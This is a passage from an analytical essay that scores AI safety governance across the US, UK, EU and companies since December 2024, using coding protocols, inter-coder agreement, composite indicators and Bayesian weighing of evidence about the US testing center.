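The scores that Wang and colleagues gave for sharing information show how large the effect can be. Two indicators came from the same promise, but the scores were 100 percent on one and 12.5 percent on the other. All 16 companies earned the point for belonging to a forum that shares safety information, because all had joined NIST's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements.

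A company can also pass without doing anything. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no such products. The average was 92 percent for all 16 companies and 84 percent for the eight to which the promise applied. A "not applicable" code would have removed this inflation. Otherwise, an observer should prefer indicators that take effort or money to satisfy, and pair each easy one with a harder one that should rise with it.

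### A protocol

The steps below would reduce these errors, though no procedure can recover a document that nobody kept.

1. Write down the indicators, the baseline, the closing date and the evidence that would count as a yes. Lodge a sealed, time-stamped copy with an archive and open it when the coding is finished, so that organizations have less chance to aim at the indicators.
2. List every body to check, using lists that predate the outcome: the 20 Seoul signatories, the ten founding members of the international network, and all relevant bills introduced since the baseline, including those that failed.
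3. Give every case one of five codes: yes, no, not applicable, unknown or not searched. Save a copy of the source and note where its information originally came from.
4. Have two people code everything separately, ideally one who expects to find abandonment and one who expects institutionalization. Publish both sets of codes along with the agreed one.
5. Send information requests and legislative questions about the unknowns.
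6. Calculate each result twice, once counting every unknown as a yes and once as a no.

Wang and colleagues came close to the fourth step. Two of them independently scored 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. That rate looks better than it is, because two people guessing would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

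kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The companies passed about 53 percent of the time. Two people who guessed "yes" at that rate would agree in about 50 percent of cases (0.53² + 0.47²). The observed agreement was 75.6 percent, so kappa is about (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.51. Wang and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", but 0.51 is moderate on the usual scale. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement, so coders should test their definitions on a few cases before they seal the list.

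Information requests work best when they ask for numbers, dates and titles, which are harder to justify withholding than the contents of documents. In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. It received no documents, but it learned part of what it wanted to know from the index. Companies have no duty to answer these requests, and courts may take years to rule on the exemptions.

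Legislators can ask about what agencies refuse to release. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter that put the halted assessments on the record, but nobody is obliged to reply to a letter from one senator. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees of both houses of Congress. Chairs can seek subpoenas, hear classified testimony in private and ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the records. They could usefully ask how many models the US center has tested before release in each quarter since January 2025, and how often an official outside the center delayed or stopped a report.

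## Combining the indicators into a verdict for December 2026

Two coders could follow that protocol, agree on nearly every fact and still disagree about whether AI safety governance was institutionalized, because the indicators point in different directions. In 2025, for example, the federal reporting requirement ended and California enacted a law on frontier developers. Reaching a verdict requires deciding how much weight to give each fact, and it is better to write those weights down than to rely on instinct.

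The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to merge many measures into one index, as in rankings of countries by competitiveness. It advises builders to decide what they want to measure before looking at the available data.

The other method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, comes from the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer. Analysts list the rival explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then compare each item with every explanation. Heuer had noticed that people tend to pick a favorite explanation and stop once they find plenty of evidence that fits it, although most of that evidence fits the rivals too. Later experiments gave little sign that the procedure makes analysts more accurate, so it is mainly useful as a record of how someone reached a judgement.

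The first method can show how far each part of AI safety governance has moved since December 2024, and the second helps explain why.

### The scoring table

The table has a row for each government or group and a column for each kind of indicator. "Practice" covers the tests, reviews and reports people actually carry out. "Independence" is the freedom to reach and publish a finding that ministers, officials or managers would dislike.

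A score of +2 means a large gain already in operation, and +1 means a smaller or less certain gain. Zero means no change, or gains and losses that roughly cancel out. A score of −1 means a partial loss, and −2 means a nearly complete loss. "Open" means the public evidence is too limited to score that cell.

| | Money and staff | Legal force | Practice | Independence | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
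| US federal government | −1: a loan ran out and the appropriation stayed flat | −2: the reporting duty ended without a replacement | +1: five companies have testing agreements, up from two | −2: the White House removed a director, and officials halted reports | −1: no full assessment of an American model since December 2024 |
| US states | Open: no figures for enforcement staff | +2: one frontier law in effect, two more enacted | Open: no public record of what companies filed | 0: California subpoenaed OpenAI, but White House pressure helped stop Utah's bill | Open: no official findings to count |
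| UK | 0: a 9 percent cash cut, but funding planned to 2029/30 | 0: no statute then or now | +1: deeper tests on more models | −1: a White House request interrupted access to models | +2: more posts each year, some unfavorable to developers |
| EU | Open: number of filled posts unknown | +1: duties for general-purpose models enforceable, others postponed | Open: little known about enforcement so far | Open: no hard case yet | +1: a code of practice for developers |
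| Companies | Open: no comparable totals | 0: California can enforce frameworks, but promises to pause are weaker | +1: more outside testing and some costly pauses | 0: outside reviewers gained power at Anthropic; OpenAI reportedly split up its risk team | +1: more frameworks, and regular risk reports from Anthropic |

Every score is a judgement, and a few are easy to dispute. The EU adopted its AI Act before the baseline, so a strict scorer could give legal force a 0 for duties that merely started on time. Someone who thinks the state laws copy what companies already did might give the states +1 instead of +2.

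Each cell's score has its own reason, so that one event doesn't lower several scores. For example, the halt in June 2026 lowers the federal government's score for independence but not for published output, which already lacked assessments of American models.

The OECD warns against mixing inputs, such as research spending, with outputs, such as new products, in an index of performance. This table mixes them because a practice becomes institutionalized partly through law, money and staff, which are inputs. The table would be a poor measure of how much anyone has reduced risk.

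Seven of the 25 cells are open, and six of them are in the rows for the US states and the EU. Those rows have the largest gains in law and the least evidence about everything else.

Heuer's test for gaps like these is to ask whether we could expect to see evidence if the activity were hidden. In his account, American intelligence agencies failed to ask this in 1998, when they reported no sign that India would soon test a nuclear weapon and India then did. The same question applies to the EU's open cell on practice. The Commission can ask a developer for information without announcing it, so the lack of announcements is little evidence that it has done nothing.

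### Three ways to add up a row

The result for each row is a weighted average of its scored cells:

row result = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

With equal weights, the UK scores (0 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 2) / 5, or +0.4. Equal weights also reflect a judgment, that a statute counts as much as a record of publication. Doubling the weight of legal force reflects the view that laws are harder to remove than other forms of support.

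The third method treats independence as a necessary condition. If a row's independence score is negative, the row gets that score or its equal-weight average, whichever is lower. If independence is open, the row has no result. The rationale is that testers who can't publish an unwelcome finding can't show the public that the rest of their work matters. The rule is strict because even secret tests can lead a company to fix a flaw.

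| | Equal weights | Equal weights, with open cells at their worst and best | Legal force doubled | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | −1.0 | No open cells | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| US states | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| UK | +0.4 | No open cells | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| EU | +1.0 | −0.8 to +1.6 | +1.0 | No result |
| Companies | +0.5 | 0 to +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Only the UK's score changes sign, and only when independence is required. Doubling the weight on legal force moves no row by more than about a third of a point. No increase in that weight would reverse a sign, because no row's legal score has the opposite sign to its average.

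The UK's reversal depends on its −1 for independence, which reflects the White House's September request to withhold models. A scorer who thinks the October reversal repaired the damage would put 0 there, and the UK would then score +0.6 under both the first and third methods.

The second column accounts for missing evidence by filling each open cell with the worst and then the best possible score, which gives a range. Averaging only the scored cells would assume that the open cells resemble them, which is risky because an agency with little to show has less reason to publish. Statisticians call this problem "not missing at random", and the OECD's example is that rich households are less likely to report their income. For the states, the worst possible score is 0, because no state had a law on frontier developers in December 2024 and so there was none to lose. The states' whole range is positive,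 while the EU could fall on either side of zero.

The scores may also be wrong where evidence exists. Suppose each of the UK's five scores is equally likely to be right, one point too high or one point too low, except that a +2 can't rise. The UK's equal-weight average then stays positive in about 75 percent of cases, falls to zero in 15 percent and turns negative in 10 percent. The same errors could not lift the federal average above zero. If Congress granted the full $28 million request and the budget score rose to +2, the federal average would still be −0.4.

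### From scores to verdicts

The scores record change since December 2024, whereas "institutionalized" and "abandoned" describe where a practice stands now. The UK institute was already well established in December 2024, so it had less room to improve than the states. A verdict therefore has to return to the minimum for an institutionalized practice, which is to have two of the four supports and to have survived a change of government and a quiet year.

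- British testing of models before release meets this minimum. It has money, staff and a routine, and it continued through the change of government in July 2024 and through 2025, before the alarms of the following spring. It fails the stricter test of having a statute.
- Federal testing in the US is surviving but unsecured. It has some money and staff and outlasted the Biden administration, but outsiders can't confirm that it accompanied major releases during 2025.
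- The federal duty to report test results is abandoned. Developers have released many major models since January 2025 without any such duty.
- Publishing a company safety framework meets the minimum among the leading developers, since it has become routine and California now requires it. A fixed promise to pause at a stated danger point does not. Most companies never made one, and Anthropic weakened its own.
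- Enforcement of the state and EU laws is unsecured, because only one of its supports, the law itself, is visible so far.

The change-of-government requirement favors older practices. State laws enacted in 2025 and 2026 could not have met it yet, however well officials enforce them.

### Updating between two readings of the federal record

The federal score shows how much the government's position worsened, but it doesn't explain why. The May 2026 agreements already count against abandonment of testing, so the closer contest is between two other readings:

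- Institutionalized: federal testing is settling into a routine, and the center controls its findings.
- Converted: the White House is turning the center to its own purposes and controls its findings.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend comparing specific rival hypotheses like these instead of comparing one hypothesis with its negation. "Not institutionalized" could be true in so many ways that nobody can say how likely a piece of evidence would be if it were true.

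Heuer would first discard evidence that fits both readings. He compares it to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. He would drop the autumn renaming because every federal agency had to change its wording. He would also drop the $28 million request because a White House might want to expand the center under either reading.

Four pieces of evidence remain. The probabilities below are judgements, and the starting odds are equal.

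| Evidence | Probability if converted | Probability if institutionalized | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "converted" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials halted published assessments | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 67% |
| The center has no permanent director | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 80% |
| Staff report informally to the White House | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 89% |
| The center issued guidance on agents that act without instruction | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 80% |

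The first three ratios are modest because each fact has an innocent explanation. Officials might pause reports while agencies write new rules, qualified directors are hard to recruit, and a president who valued the center might want it closer. The guidance is evidence against conversion, because a converted center would be less likely to work on a risk that involves no attacker.

On these numbers, the evidence favors conversion by 4 to 1. But the calculation multiplies the first three ratios as if each fact were independent evidence.

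### One cause, three signs

The halt, the vacancy and the reporting line could all follow from a single White House decision to take direct charge of the center. Suppose, again as a judgement, that the White House has an 80 percent chance of making that decision if the center is being converted and a 20 percent chance if testing is being institutionalized. Suppose also that each of the three signs has a 70 percent chance of appearing if the decision is made and a 20 percent chance if it is not.

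Taken alone, each sign then has exactly the probabilities in the table:

if converted: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

if institutionalized: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

The probability of seeing all three together is different:

if converted: 0.8 × 0.7³ + 0.2 × 0.2³ = 0.276

if institutionalized: 0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.075

The joint likelihood ratio is 0.276 / 0.075, or about 3.7, whereas treating the signs as independent gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Further signs of the same decision would add very little. Even certainty that the White House made the decision would only raise the ratio to 4, because the decision is four times as likely under conversion (0.8 / 0.2).

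Under Fairfield and Charman's rule, the probability of each new item should take into account the evidence already counted. Once an observer knows about the halt, the vacancy is less surprising under both readings, so it does less to distinguish between them.

| Evidence, in order | Ratio if independent | Chance of "converted" | Ratio if one cause | Chance of "converted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on assessments | 2 | 67% | 2 | 67% |
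| No permanent director | 2 | 80% | 1.5 | 75% |
| Reporting line | 2 | 89% | 1.2 | 79% |
| Guidance on agents | 0.5 | 80% | 0.5 | 65% |

The chance of conversion is probably between 65 and 80 percent. There is good reason to think the halt and the reporting line share a cause, because the national cyber director reportedly has a role in both. It is less clear whether the vacancy shares that cause, because the public record doesn't show why Chris Fall resigned as director. If the vacancy has a separate cause and the other two signs share one, the chance of conversion is about 75 percent.

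Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring evidence in decibels, like sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

The four items of federal evidence add up to 6.0 decibels in favor of conversion if they are independent, and 2.6 if the first three share a cause. The lower total is slightly below the smallest change in loudness most people notice, about 3 decibels, and far below the roughly 30 that is treated as decisive. The federal evidence therefore leans toward conversion, but too weakly to settle the matter for anyone who started with a firm view. Using the 2.6-decibel total, an observer who began with a 20 percent belief in conversion would end at about 32 percent, and one who began at 80 percent would end at 88.

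Recognizing that the signs are linked isn't enough to prevent the error. *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence* (Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2024) asked 80 people to judge whether a patient had a tumor or a suspect was guilty after two investigators reached the same conclusion. In some cases the second investigator had already read the first one's report. Participants recognized the dependence when asked about it, but it made no significant difference to their estimates. An observer who writes down the ratios at least has to apply the discount.

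The sources behind the facts may also depend on each other. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that share evidence, sources that talk to each other and sources with a common background. All three could apply to former officials of such a small office. The paper also shows that the usual tools for such calculations break down when every source talks to every other, so no exact correction is available.

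Dependence between indicators doesn't always weaken the evidence, however. If nobody knows whether a measuring device works, several matching readings from it also raise confidence in the device. An observer therefore has to work out how the indicators are connected before giving them less weight.

### The objection to a single score

The most serious objection to the scoring table is that it averages unlike things. Money, statutes and published reports have no common unit, and nobody has established how many assessments make up for a lost power. The OECD's handbook calls this problem compensability, meaning that a high score in one column can hide a low score in another. With equal weights, the UK's publication record more than offsets the interruption of its testing, but a reader who cares about access to new models would reject that trade-off.

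A geometric average penalizes low scores more heavily, but this only partly solves the problem. For the UK, adding 3 to each score to make them all positive, taking the geometric average and subtracting 3 again gives about +0.2 instead of +0.4. The third method prevents high scores from offsetting a low one, but only when the low score is for independence.

Averaging the five rows gives a worldwide score that is too unreliable to quote. The average is +0.38 whether the rows are weighted equally or legal force is counted double, which suggests that AI safety governance has advanced a little. If independence is required, and the EU is left out for lack of a result, the average is −0.38, so the sign depends on the method. The score also gives the EU the same importance as a few American states, and it counts California's law twice, once for the states and once for the companies that must obey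 it.

The row scores are easier to defend, because the cells behind them show where people disagree. Casey Newton's argument that the AI industry again faced something like the Biden arrangement rests on the practice column. Meyer's forecast that the center was finished rested on money and staff, and those who say the White House sidelined or silenced it look mainly to independence and published output. All of them could agree on every score in the federal row and still disagree about what it means, because they weight the columns differently. Heuer's matrix also lets people with different conclusions find the exact item they disagree on.

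This defense works only if readers see the cells along with the score. The OECD, which publishes its own indexes, acknowledges that users easily and often misinterpret an index when they can't see how it was built.

People who disagree about the verdict could state their weights before they see any scores. The OECD's handbook describes a procedure in which each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. Suppose a reader has 100 points for the five columns, gives some to a favored column, and splits the rest evenly among the other four. The federal row comes out positive only if practice gets more than 60 points, and the UK row comes out negative only if independence gets more than 42.
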